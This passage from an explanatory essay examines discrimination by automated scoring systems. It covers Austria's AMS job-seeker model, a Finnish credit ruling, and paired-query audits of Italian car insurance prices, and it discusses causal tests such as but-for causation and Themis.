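The program put 33% of the young people in the wrong group. About two-thirds of them had not reached the target of three months' work within seven months, so a program that rated nobody high would have been right about as often. Half of those it rated high did not reach the target, although AMS had reported in its documentation that 73% of such predictions were correct. It also failed to give a high rating to 85% of the people who reached the target.

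The model's error rates differed between women and men. About 39% of the women and 30% of the men found enough work to meet the target. Achterhold and colleagues' measures imply that the model rated about 21% of the women and 2% of the men high. Among the people who did not find enough work, and so could have used support, the share wrongly rated high was 19 percentage points larger for women. These figures are rough because the model rated only about 20 of the 200 people high.

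Critics of the 2018 formula had complained that it gave women lower scores. The finding here concerns a different model, the one for young adults, where women lost out because their scores were too high. In this model, being a woman adds 0.20, while care duties, which again count only for women, subtract 1.05. The weight of 0.20 proves a direct effect of sex, as −0.14 does in the 2018 formula. The effect is easier to call adverse here, because a young woman without children could end up in the high group and lose support that a young man with the same record would receive.

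The gap in error rates would not have proved direct discrimination without the weight in the formula. Achterhold and colleagues note that their fairness measures are observational and suggest adding causal methods.

They also tried several ways to reduce the gap, and one of the most effective was to apply different thresholds to the model's predictions for women and men. This cut the gap from 19 points to 4, but the share of high ratings that proved correct fell from 50% to 38%. It also makes a job seeker's group depend on sex a second time. Someone who wants equal error rates may accept that, but the repaired system still fails noninterference.

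### The defence that the score is accurate

In its reply to epicenter.works, AMS wrote that prejudice in the labour market reappears in its scoring system and that leaving it out would distort the results. It gave the example of a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness and can no longer practise his profession. AMS argued that if the program ignored his age and illness, it would rate his chances as excellent, and he would hardly feel that AMS was taking him seriously. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, defended the pessimistic scores as a picture of the "harsh reality" of the job market, according to lecture slides by the researcher Allhutter.

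The example is persuasive mainly because the man's illness keeps him from going back to his old profession, which is a fact about him. The 27-year-old woman has the same schooling, work history and district as the man she is compared with, but her score is lower because of what happened to other women. Even if the weight is accurate on average, a program that applies it to her treats her differently because of her sex.

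Catherine Barnard, a law professor at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that the procedure would probably breach the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work. Miriam Kullmann, a legal scholar in Vienna, knew of no way to justify it. Both commented before any court had considered the question, and neither comment settles whether a lower score counts as worse treatment.

Accuracy is also a weak reason to keep sex in this formula. On its own, the weight of −0.14 can change the chance by at most 3.5 percentage points, whereas spells of unemployment in at least three of the past four years raise the reference person's chance from 52% to 89%. AMS called work history the strongest influence in the model, so leaving out sex might have reduced accuracy only slightly.

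A better defence is that AMS needs to know about disadvantage in order to correct it. If employers prefer men, a score that ignores sex will overestimate some women's prospects, and AMS may give them less help than they need. Kopf defended the score this way in a written reply to critics, saying that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women and that few women were in the low group. But the defence fails if a lower score means that a woman loses a training place instead of getting more help. The commitment was also less firm than it sounded, because AMS had told the ombud in April 2019 that the share might not stay at 50%.

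### What the courts decided

The court dispute was about data protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless AMS found a proper legal basis by then. AMS had planned to make the system compulsory for advisers on the same day. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because advisers made the final decision.

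The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned that ruling three years later. Following a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores, it held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the score largely determines what happens next, even if a person signs off at the end. The lower court had not established how much the score determined a job-seeker's group, so it had to reconsider the case.

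On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time. It found that advisers kept full power to decide and could use other information to override the program, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still file an extraordinary one.

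The ruling did not decide whether AMAS discriminated against women. An adviser can have full authority and still be influenced by a score that depends on sex. AMS told the ombud that early versions of its predictions matched advisers' own assessments in three cases out of four, but this does not show how often advisers would have followed a score they had already seen. Barnard thought that advisers' discretion would be no defence to a discrimination claim in any case.

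To measure the effect of sex on the final decision, a researcher would have to give advisers otherwise identical files, some with the score AMAS calculated for a man and some with the score it calculated for a woman, and compare the support they offered. That experiment is no longer possible with the original system because the 2020 ban forced AMS to delete its data and nearly everything it had developed, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Kopf said after the 2025 ruling that AMS would not revive the project.

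## A refused loan in Finland: whether sex and language caused one decision

The dispute over Austria's job-seeker score ended without anyone showing that sex had changed the support a particular person received. A Finnish tribunal did make such a finding about one man's loan application. In July 2015 he tried to buy building materials on credit from an online shop, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated part of the country.

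According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason, and later said it had relied on a statistical credit score. Neither the company's records nor the credit register showed any missed payments, so his score depended on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. The company did not ask about his income.

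The scoring system used population statistics to work out how common bad credit records were in each group, and gave fewer points to groups where they were more common. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than the country's Swedish-speaking minority. The tribunal noted that the man would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

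Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated his complaint for more than a year and then took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that the practice was direct multiple discrimination, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which Svea Ekonomi would have to pay only if it did not change its policy within six months. The company announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final.

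The company had argued that the law allows different treatment for an acceptable aim if the means are proportionate. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is such an aim, but held that a lender must look at the applicant's own finances and payment history and cannot decide solely from "the behaviour and characteristics of others". Sargeant and Magnusson, who quote this passage, also describe how the tribunal dealt with each input. EU law already barred sex as an actuarial factor in financial services, and scoring by language would separate customers along ethnic lines. The company had produced no evidence that where people lived predicted whether they would repay. Age was the only input the tribunal thought a lender might sometimes use, for young people with little credit history.

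Svea Ekonomi also lost a data protection case in Finland. The two cases are easy to confuse because both applicants were buying building supplies, but the tribunal's decision of 21 March 2018 concerned a younger man. The applicant in the data protection case was 83, according to GDPR Register. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (European Data Protection Board, 2019) reports that the company had applied a fixed upper age limit. The Ombudsman rejected the limit because age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay, and ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the applicant.

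### Changing one thing at a time

Pasi Väre, who ran Svea Ekonomi's Finnish business, told the news outlet MTV Uutiset that lending always involves an overall assessment and that place of residence was only one part of the scoring. The refusal probably did have several causes. Almost every decision does, so courts need a test that still works when other factors contributed. They usually apply the but-for test, asking whether the outcome would have been different if the protected attribute had been different.

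The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) explains the test in detail. Three employers had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender, and the question was whether they had done so "because of" sex under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Anything that changes the outcome is a but-for cause, and there can be several. When one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the crash. If an employer dismisses every female Yankees fan but would keep a male one, he dismisses those women because of sex. Under this test Väre could not avoid liability by pointing to residence, since sex and residence can both be causes of the same refusal.

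Whether sex is a but-for cause depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The Court compared a man dismissed for being attracted to men with a hypothetical woman who is also attracted to men and whom the employer keeps. Only the employee's sex differs, so sex is a but-for cause. The employers instead compared gay men with lesbians, whom they would also have dismissed. But that comparison changes both the employee's sex and the sex of the people the employee is attracted to, and the effects of the two changes offset each other.

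British courts had adopted the but-for test thirty years earlier. Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that let people in free once they reached pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. She got in free, but he had to pay. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because it looked for the council's subjective reason, according to the case summary *James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990) HL*. The House of Lords reversed this. Brightmine's *Sex discrimination* (1990) reports that the Lords asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and did not require him to prove that his sex was the council's subjective reason. His wife was the comparison, since she was the same age and at the same pool.

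Anyone with Svea Ekonomi's points for each group could test how the man's sex affected his score without finding a real woman of the same age for comparison. They could change "male" to "female" in his file, keep his age, language, address and clean record the same, and add up the score again. That is also the most sensible way to read the tribunal's remark about what would have happened if he had been a woman.

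### One refusal or the whole system

The rule that gave men fewer points is an example of type causation. Like the other lender's two income thresholds, it did not necessarily decide every refusal. To find actual causation, a court has to establish what would have happened to a particular person. The Finnish tribunal did this when it found that the same man would have passed the credit scoring if he had been a woman.

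A claimant normally needs actual causation because he wants something for himself, such as the loan or compensation for losing it. A court can't award him that merely because the system gives men fewer points. A defendant can't defeat his claim by pointing to averages either. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch stressed that Title VII protects each "individual", so an employer who mistreats one woman because of her sex can't defend himself by showing that he favours women overall. An official who wants to stop a practice is in a different position. The Finnish ombudsman was asking for a prohibition as well as a finding about one customer. For the prohibition, it arguably mattered more that the points would keep affecting people than that they had decided this man's application.

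In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator who certifies a bank's lending system and later handles complaints about it, and they define fairness separately for each task. The system is fair as a whole if it meets a condition much like noninterference, with sensitive variables such as sex or ethnicity as the protected inputs. It is fair to one applicant if no change to that applicant's sensitive variables would change the decision. Both definitions require identical decisions, not just equal probabilities, because Chockler and Halpern want the system to be fair to each person.

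Checking one complaint is far easier than certifying a system. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible applicants, and Chockler and Halpern prove that certification is co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. For a complaint, the regulator only has to try the combinations of sensitive variables. If Svea Ekonomi had recorded two sexes, three language groups, six age bands and 300 areas, the check would take 10,800 runs, which a computer could finish quickly.

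The regulator must also know how the bank calculates its inputs. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank is allowed to use salary and to convert it into an internal currency. The conversion changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then decide entirely by sex. A regulator who changed the entry for sex but kept the converted salary would see no effect, because the last digit still encodes the applicant's original sex entry.

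### When two attributes act together

The Finnish finding was convenient because changing either sex or language would have been enough to reverse the refusal. For an invented example where this isn't true, suppose the man scores 85 points, being a woman adds 25, and speaking Swedish adds 30.

| Entries for sex and language | Points | Pass mark 100 | Pass mark 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, Finnish | 85 | Refused | Refused |
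| Female, Finnish | 110 | Approved | Refused |
| Male, Swedish | 115 | Approved | Refused |
| Female, Swedish | 140 | Approved | Approved |

With a pass mark of 100, sex and language are each a but-for cause of the refusal. With a pass mark of 130, changing only the man's sex or only his language would not change the decision, so a court that follows the simple test finds that neither caused it. Yet he would have got the loan if the lender had applied neither penalty. The lender can answer a complaint about sex by saying it would also have refused a Finnish-speaking woman, and a complaint about language by saying it would also have refused a Swedish-speaking man. The simple test therefore gives a lender that discriminates on both grounds a defence that it would not have if it discriminated on only one.

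Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the simple test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2005 that deals with such cases, and Halpern later simplified it. In the simplified version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
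2. Changing those facts, while holding some others (or none) as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

With a pass mark of 130, neither being male nor speaking Finnish satisfies condition 2 on its own. Together they do, because changing both gives 140 points. The pair is therefore the cause, and sex and language are each part of it. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant facts. If the man's age made no difference to his points, changing his sex, language and age together would also get him the loan, but age would not be part of the cause because changing sex and language is enough. With a pass mark of 100, sex and language are two separate causes under condition 3.

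The 2005 version gives a slightly different result at 130 because it counts sex as a cause in its own right. Under this version, a court can first suppose that the man spoke Swedish. He would then still be refused as a man, with 115 points, but approved as a woman, with 140. This version is more useful for a claim that has to name one attribute.

Condition 2 lets an analyst hold other facts fixed, which matters when one effect of an attribute hides another. Chockler and Halpern describe a system that records a low salary and low impulsivity for every woman, and a high salary and high impulsivity for every man. It approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. Changing a woman's entry to "male" changes both inputs, but she still gets the loan, so the system passes their test. If the regulator treats salary as an allowed variable, which stays fixed during the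 test, the same change leaves her with a low salary and high impulsivity. The system then refuses her and fails the test. Her sex is also a cause of her approval under Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets an analyst hold her salary at its actual value.

Chockler and Halpern build their test on Halpern and Pearl's structural equations but do not use the definition of actual cause. Their test for a single applicant lets any number of sensitive variables change together, which is enough to catch the refusal when the pass mark is 130. The test is therefore broader than the simple but-for test, but it is narrower than the definition of actual cause, and that difference matters in court. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and a higher income would add 50 points. Changing both sex and language gives 140, so the man is refused even without either penalty. Changing sex and income gives 160, so his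 sex is still part of a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. But a lender may lawfully count income against him, and a court should ask what he would have received with the income he had. Chockler and Halpern keep income fixed and find the system fair to him, which seems the better answer to a complaint about this refusal.

Their test also counts the system as unfair to a woman who passes with 110 points when the pass mark is 100, because she would fail as a man. She has no complaint, so a court would have to add that changing the protected characteristic must improve the outcome.

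The Finnish authorities seem to have been alert to combinations of attributes. The ombudsman asked the tribunal to consider gender, age, language "and their combined effect", according to her statement on Equinet's website. A tribunal that considers the combined effect can reach the right result at 130 without Halpern and Pearl's mathematics, as long as it doesn't insist on testing each attribute separately.

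### Whether software needs a motive

Motive is irrelevant under British law, a rule that XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* traces to *James*. In the United States, disparate treatment must be intentional, as Gorsuch repeats in *Bostock*. A defendant there might argue that software has no intentions and that nobody meant it to lower a woman's score.

That is a weak answer for a system like Svea Ekonomi's, in which people chose the inputs. They may have had no hostility towards men or Finnish speakers and wanted only to avoid losses. But in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), which Gorsuch relies on, an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women tend to live longer. This violated Title VII even though the employer could have called it a life-expectancy adjustment. Gorsuch points out that burning down a neighbour's house is arson even if the aim is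 to improve the view. Similarly, the employer must intend the different treatment, but it doesn't matter what the employer hopes to achieve by it.

Liability is harder to decide when nobody chose the effect. Suppose an employer buys hiring software that learned from past applications, and nobody there knows that it gives women lower scores when their sex is entered. The best argument for liability comes from the words "because of", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring but-for causation. Gorsuch even treats saying that the employer intentionally relied in part on an employee's sex as equivalent to saying that changing the employee's sex would have led to a different choice. If the two are equivalent, a paired query that produces a different decision proves both. There is also a practical argument that if ignorance is a defence, an employer has a reason not to test its software.

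However, the employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they had dismissed the workers, so the Court did not have to decide whether causation is enough when nobody intended to treat anyone differently. Gorsuch also uses the word "intentionally" throughout. Since 1991, Congress has let Title VII plaintiffs win compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. If courts stopped asking about intent, an employer deceived by a software vendor could face the same kind of damages as one who had set out to exclude women.

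The objection is stronger as a reading of existing law. A sentence written about employers who knew what they were doing is weak support for dropping a requirement that the same opinion repeats. But an employer can rely on the objection only while it doesn't know that sex affects its software's decisions. If it keeps the software after someone has shown it a pair of applications with different results, it is choosing to let sex count, which is close to what the Los Angeles employer did with its pension fund.

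### When the employer would have refused anyway

In 1991 Congress gave Title VII plaintiffs an alternative to the but-for test. They can win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. As Gorsuch notes, an employer can then be liable even where sex was not a but-for cause. Under the same Act, if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without the forbidden factor, the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the plaintiff. It can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop and award legal fees.

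Suppose an employer used the invented points to choose whom to interview, with national origin in place of language, since Title VII names national origin. At a pass mark of 150, the man would fail even with 140 points. He could argue that sex and origin were motivating factors because both lowered his score, but the employer could prove that it would have rejected him anyway. He might get an order against the scoring system, but no compensation for the lost interview. This result is reasonable because the order would stop a practice that will harm other people, and he would not receive compensation for a harm he did not suffer.

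With a cutoff of 130, the outcome depends on which penalties the court removes when it asks whether the employer would have made the same decision. If it removes only the penalty for sex, the man has 110 points and the employer escapes damages. If it removes both penalties, he has 140 and the employer doesn't escape them. Removing both fits better with *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the case that led Congress to act. The plurality there required the employer to show that a legitimate reason alone would have led it to the same decision, and a penalty for national origin isn't a legitimate reason. But the 1991 text refers to a single forbidden factor, so an employer could still argue for removing one penalty at a time.

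The motivating-factor rule is part of Title VII, which covers only employment, so a borrower might not be able to use it. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, can apply to lenders. But in *Comcast* (2020), a unanimous Supreme Court required plaintiffs under that law to prove that race was a but-for cause of their injury, as the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* explains. If a lender penalized both race and sex, and a borrower would have been approved only without both penalties, a court that changed only one trait at a time would reject the claim.

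## Italian car insurance: changing one answer on the form

The Finnish tribunal found out how Svea Ekonomi awarded its points, but Italian car insurers keep their pricing formulas secret. They do quote a price to anyone who fills in a form, so a tester can change one answer and compare the prices. Udo Enwereuzor, an adviser at an Italian non-profit who has both Italian and Nigerian nationality, did this by telephone in 2002. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, he called the same insurer twice, gave a different nationality the second time and got a different price.

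In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) ran paired queries online with 2,160 fictitious drivers to test whether a driver's sex or birthplace affected the price when every other answer stayed the same.

### What insurers may ask and what they may use

A 2004 EU directive banned sex-based differences in individual premiums, but it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged this exemption. On 1 March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice declared it invalid because an exemption with no end date conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to use sex to price new individual policies, even if accurate statistics show that risk differs by sex. *ECJ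 finally paves the way for unisex premiums and benefits in insurance*, a case note in the German Law Journal, interprets the judgment as treating such prices as direct discrimination that cannot be justified.

Insurers may still ask for a customer's sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let them use it to calculate totals, such as the reserves they hold against future claims, so a question about sex on the form does not show that an insurer is breaking the rule. Insurers may also charge more for cars with large engines, even if more men drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

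The rules on birthplace are weaker. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen living in Italy sued his insurer over a 30% surcharge for his citizenship, and in 2012 Italy's anti-discrimination office recommended that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same. In a November 2014 letter, the insurance regulator, IVASS, described surcharges for people born in certain countries as highly discriminatory, according to Cronache di ordinario razzismo's *Ivass stop tariffe rc auto discriminatorie*. IVASS asked companies to stop taking country of birth into account, but this was guidance, not a binding ban. It is less clear that the letter covers people born in a particular Italian city.

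### Drivers who differed in one answer

Fabris and colleagues used a popular comparison website, which sends a driver's answers to several insurers and lists their quotes from cheapest to dearest. The insurance groups on the site covered over 60% of the Italian market. Over 17 days in July 2020, the researchers varied seven answers on its form:

| Answer | Values |
|---|---|
| Sex | Female, male |
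| Birthplace | Milan, Rome, Naples, Romania, Ghana, Laos |
| Age | 18, 25, 32 |
| City of residence | Milan, Rome, Naples |
| Car | New with a small petrol engine, old with a large diesel engine |
| Distance per year | 10,000 km, 30,000 km |
| Claims history | Five classes from best to worst, or no record |

These values give 2,592 combinations. The researchers left out the 432 in which an 18-year-old drives the more powerful car, because Italian law forbids it. Every driver was single, childless and employed. Each query returned between 5 and 12 quotes, for a total of 19,608 from nine companies.

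To compare two drivers, Fabris and colleagues reduced each page of results to one price, either the cheapest quote or the average of the five cheapest, and subtracted one driver's price from the other's. The design contains 1,080 pairs that differ only in sex, and 360 pairs for each comparison between Milan and another birthplace. The researchers also repeated some queries unchanged to see how much prices varied anyway.

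The table gives the results for the five cheapest quotes. A positive figure means the first driver named pays more. The last column leaves out the most extreme 5% of differences at each end.

| Comparison | Pairs within €5 | Median difference | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome or Milan | 5% | +€7 | −€202 to +€240 |
| Born in Naples or Milan | 6% | +€53 | −€50 to +€331 |
| Born in Romania or Milan | 9% | +€39 | −€86 to +€225 |
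| Born in Ghana or Milan | 5% | +€84 | −€48 to +€521 |
| Born in Laos or Milan | 6% | +€78 | −€60 to +€437 |
| Woman or man | 39% | €0 | −€173 to +€187 |
| Identical drivers | 89% | €0 | −€6 to +€11 |

Birthplace clearly affected the prices that drivers saw, and mostly favoured people born in Milan. Neither men nor women consistently got lower prices, but prices differed by more than €5 in 61% of the pairs of forms that differed only in sex, compared with 11% of the pairs with identical answers. An analyst who compared only the average prices for men and women would have found almost no difference.

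The price differences between drivers born in Rome and Milan also don't always favour the same birthplace. One insurer, Mps, suggested to AlgorithmWatch that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and use quieter roads, which could explain this. A discount for them would favour a Rome-born driver in Milan and a Milan-born driver in Rome. But an insurer that gives this discount is still using birthplace to set the price.

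### The €1,000 surcharge

These figures combine several insurers, but four of the nine did not appear to use sex or birthplace at all, which weakens any claim that insurers need them. Fabris and colleagues give separate figures for one product, from a company they call c1. In December 2020 they collected 288 quotes from that company's own website for 32-year-olds with good claims histories.

| Comparison on c1's website | Pairs within €5 | Median difference | 95th percentile |
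|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome or Milan | 29% | +€16 | +€121 |
| Born in Naples or Milan | 20% | +€144 | +€294 |
| Born in Romania or Milan | 42% | €0 | +€124 |
| Born in Ghana or Milan | 8% | +€213 | +€1,116 |
| Born in Laos or Milan | 8% | +€213 | +€1,116 |
| Woman or man | 80% | €0 | +€14 |
| Identical drivers | 96% | €0 | €0 |

The surcharge of about €1,000 for a driver born in Laos is therefore an extreme case. The website check included only 48 pairs comparing Laos with Milan, so two or three of them determine the highest figure. The surcharge is still more than twice the average Italian premium, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Rc auto* puts at €422 for the second quarter of 2026, although young drivers pay more.

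Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so the company can hardly have learned from experience that people born in Laos drive badly. The figures for Ghana and Laos are identical, so the company may have put both countries in one broad category. The surcharge can't be explained by where a person learned to drive, although one insurer had told the anti-discrimination office that birthplace was a proxy for this, since c1's form also asked when the driver had arrived in Italy. The fictitious drivers had arrived in 2004, two years before getting their licences.

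### The audit four years later

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024, with three of the original researchers on the team. They ran 7,680 queries on a comparison website and received quotes from six companies. They replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, the birthplaces of Italy's largest African and Asian communities, and also varied marital status, education and employment. Because the site blocked some automated queries, they entered others by hand and dropped several values, including Romania, age 18 and residence in Rome.

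| Comparison, five cheapest quotes | Median in 2020 | Median in 2024 | Within €5 in 2020 | Within €5 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome or Milan | +€7 | +€2 | 5% | 71% |
| Born in Naples or Milan | +€53 | +€113 | 6% | 4% |
| Woman or man | €0 | €0 | 39% | 78% |
| Identical drivers | €0 | €0 | 89% | 98% |

The effect of birthplace persisted. A driver born in Morocco was typically quoted €252 more than one born in Milan, and a driver born in China €128 more. Even for the cheapest quote, the median gaps were €125 and €103, respectively. The difference between Rome and Milan almost disappeared, while the gap for Naples doubled. Sex changed the price less often. But the two audits used different driver profiles and covered different insurers, so these shifts do not show that any company changed its formula.

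The added answers about education and employment also affected the price. Drivers with no qualifications typically paid €99 more than drivers with a master's degree, and jobseekers €22 more than employees. The form asks for age directly, and both drivers in each pair are the same age, so education and employment seem unlikely to be stand-ins for age, though Rondina and colleagues suggest they might be.

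Living in Naples instead of Milan raised the median price by €278, more than any change of birthplace. Residence is easy to confuse with birthplace, but drivers can change only their residence. A bill before the Italian parliament would stop drivers' postcodes from affecting premiums, according to QuiFinanza's *Riforma Rc auto, stop alla differenza Nord-Sud* (2026). It would not remove a surcharge for being born in Naples or Morocco.

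*Pricing risk* (Byrne, 2024), an audit in Ireland, had a different result. It collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers' websites for drivers in 20 places. Women and men received the same quotes on average, and so did people in the same place whose names suggested different ethnic groups. Place of residence and occupation did affect prices, and quotes were higher in areas with more crime, deprivation and ethnic diversity.

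Byrne concludes that the EU ban on pricing by sex is working well in Ireland. The evidence supports this only for average prices. In Italy the median difference between quotes for women and men was also zero, but sex still changed many individual quotes.

### Why randomization is hardly needed

A fictitious driver has no characteristics apart from the answers on the form, so a tester can change one answer and keep everything else the same. If the system always gives the same price for the same answers, a single pair of quotes with different prices proves that the changed answer affected the price. The test doesn't need randomization, which drug trials use because patients differ in ways that nobody has measured.

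Random order is useful when prices may change during the test. If a tester always asked for the man's quote first and the insurer raised its prices every hour, women would appear to be charged more because of their sex. Fabris and colleagues therefore ran the 12 combinations of sex and birthplace one after another, in random order, before changing any other answer. To measure the drift in prices, they repeated the first query at the end of a group of 12, but because of a design flaw they did this for only 71 of the 180 groups. These precautions deal with slow changes, but would not be enough if the system learned from the tester's own queries.

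The controls in the 2024 audit show that rare glitches can also distort an average. In about 98% of the identical pairs, the two prices were within €5 of each other, yet the mean difference for the five cheapest quotes was €10. A few identical queries must have produced prices hundreds of euros apart. The mean difference between women and men was only €4, less than the difference between identical queries, so a tester can conclude very little from it.

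A comparison website adds a separate uncertainty because it could alter insurers' prices or choose which offers to show. This is unlikely to explain the birthplace gaps, since the same pattern appeared on c1's own website six months later, but that check covered only one product from one company. Byrne avoided the problem by querying insurers directly.

Insurers can also object that the test drivers are fictitious. AlgorithmWatch's reporter found that prices at four companies varied with birthplace. One of them, Genertel, denied using birthplace. A spokesperson said that invented details produce a "non-real profile" that matches nothing in the company's databases, which can affect the price. The researchers replied that the method works as long as the profiles are plausible, and AlgorithmWatch points out that IVASS uses the same method. Genertel's answer also doesn't explain why prices differed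 by birthplace, since both drivers in a pair are fictitious and a missing database record should affect both prices in the same way.

Missing quotes are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an insurer offers a Milan-born driver a policy for €600 and offers nothing to an otherwise identical driver born in Ghana. A tester who compares prices only when both drivers receive one would drop this pair, even though getting no offer is the worst treatment. Italian law requires insurers to offer this compulsory cover to every driver, so a missing quote may be a problem in itself.

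In 2020, company c1 never appeared in the results for 18-year-olds, and another company appeared for only 26% of the drivers living in Naples. In 2024, one company made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco. But an offer can also be absent by chance. In 2020, 17% of pairs of identical forms produced quote counts that differed by one.

Missing offers explain much of the largest gap between women's and men's quotes. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of pairs in which the man's cheapest quote was furthest below the woman's. In 84% of them, the company that gave the man his cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's page. The wide range for sex in the 2020 results therefore does not show how much any one insurer changed its price. c1's website provides better evidence. Changing the driver's sex there changed the price by more than €5 in 20% of pairs, usually by a small amount.

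### Measuring how often the answer changes

That 20% is close to the causal discrimination score, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) define in *Fairness Testing* as the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the protected input changes the output. If the protected input has more than two values, an input counts if at least one other value changes the output. A deterministic system that scores zero over all possible inputs satisfies noninterference.

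Their program, Themis, estimates the score automatically. The user supplies the software to test and a list of its inputs with their permitted values. Themis fills in an application at random, runs the software on it, and then tries the other values of the protected input until the output changes or no values remain. It repeats this with new applications until the estimate is precise enough. The user doesn't have to supply the correct decisions, because Themis only compares outputs with each other. For prices, the user must also decide how large a difference counts, as Fabris and colleagues did with their €5 limit.

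Suppose a tester picks 20 drivers at random and asks an insurer for two quotes per driver, one with "male" on the form and one with "female".

| Price with "female" instead of "male" | Drivers | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 14 | €0 |
| €40 higher | 4 | +€160 |
| €80 lower | 2 | −€160 |

The average price gap is zero because the increases and reductions cancel out. The price changed for 6 of the 20 drivers, so the estimated score is 30%. Themis calculates the margin of error as

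margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where p is the share of drivers whose price changed, r is the number of drivers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.20. The confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 10% to 50%. If the share stayed at 30%, the tester would need 323 drivers to reduce the margin to five percentage points.

The formula fails when no price changes, because p is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, however few queries were made. A tester who finds no change in 1,000 randomly drawn drivers can be 95% confident only that the score is below about 0.3%. If the form allows a million different drivers, sex could still affect the price for nearly 3,000 of them.

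If a system is consistent, meaning it always gives the same price for the same query, the interval reflects only chance in the choice of drivers. Some audits use regression, which fits an equation to the quotes to estimate how much each answer contributes to the price. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual standard errors for these estimates are invalid when the system is consistent. They treat the gap between the equation and the actual price as random noise, but the gap exists because the equation is too simple. Byrne's comparisons rely on regressions, so their statistical tests call for some caution.

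The causal discrimination score counts a €6 difference the same as a €1,000 one, so it does not show who loses or how much. The average gap shows the overall direction and size, but it can hide effects that cancel out. Galhotra and colleagues found an example among 20 versions of financial software, in a decision tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 and was designed to avoid discriminating by sex. Its rates of positive predictions for women and men differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the entry for sex reversed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The two figures imply that switching from one sex to the other changed about 5.9% of predictions in one direction and 5.4% in the other.

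Themis can also test several protected inputs together, which would catch the combined effect of sex and language that testing each one alone can miss. When sex, race and marital status could all change, the same decision tree reversed its prediction for 77.2% of inputs. Adding another protected input can never lower the score, so once one combination exceeds the user's limit, Themis skips every larger combination that contains it. On average, this cut the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148.

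The score depends on which inputs the tester includes. Themis draws every permitted combination with equal probability, so a random form might describe a 19-year-old widow with a doctorate. *FairLay-ML* (2023) objects that real people are not distributed this way. Galhotra and colleagues let the user supply realistic cases instead, but warn that this can hide discrimination. An insurer that wants to know how many of its customers are affected should sample from its customers. It should also include unusual combinations if it wants to find out whether the system uses sex at all.

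## Job ads on Google: a randomized experiment on a changing system

Google's advertising network is much less stable than a car insurer's website. Two people with identical profiles who open the same news page at the same moment may see different ads. An experiment on whether gender affects the ads therefore needs a statistical test that works even when the system keeps changing.

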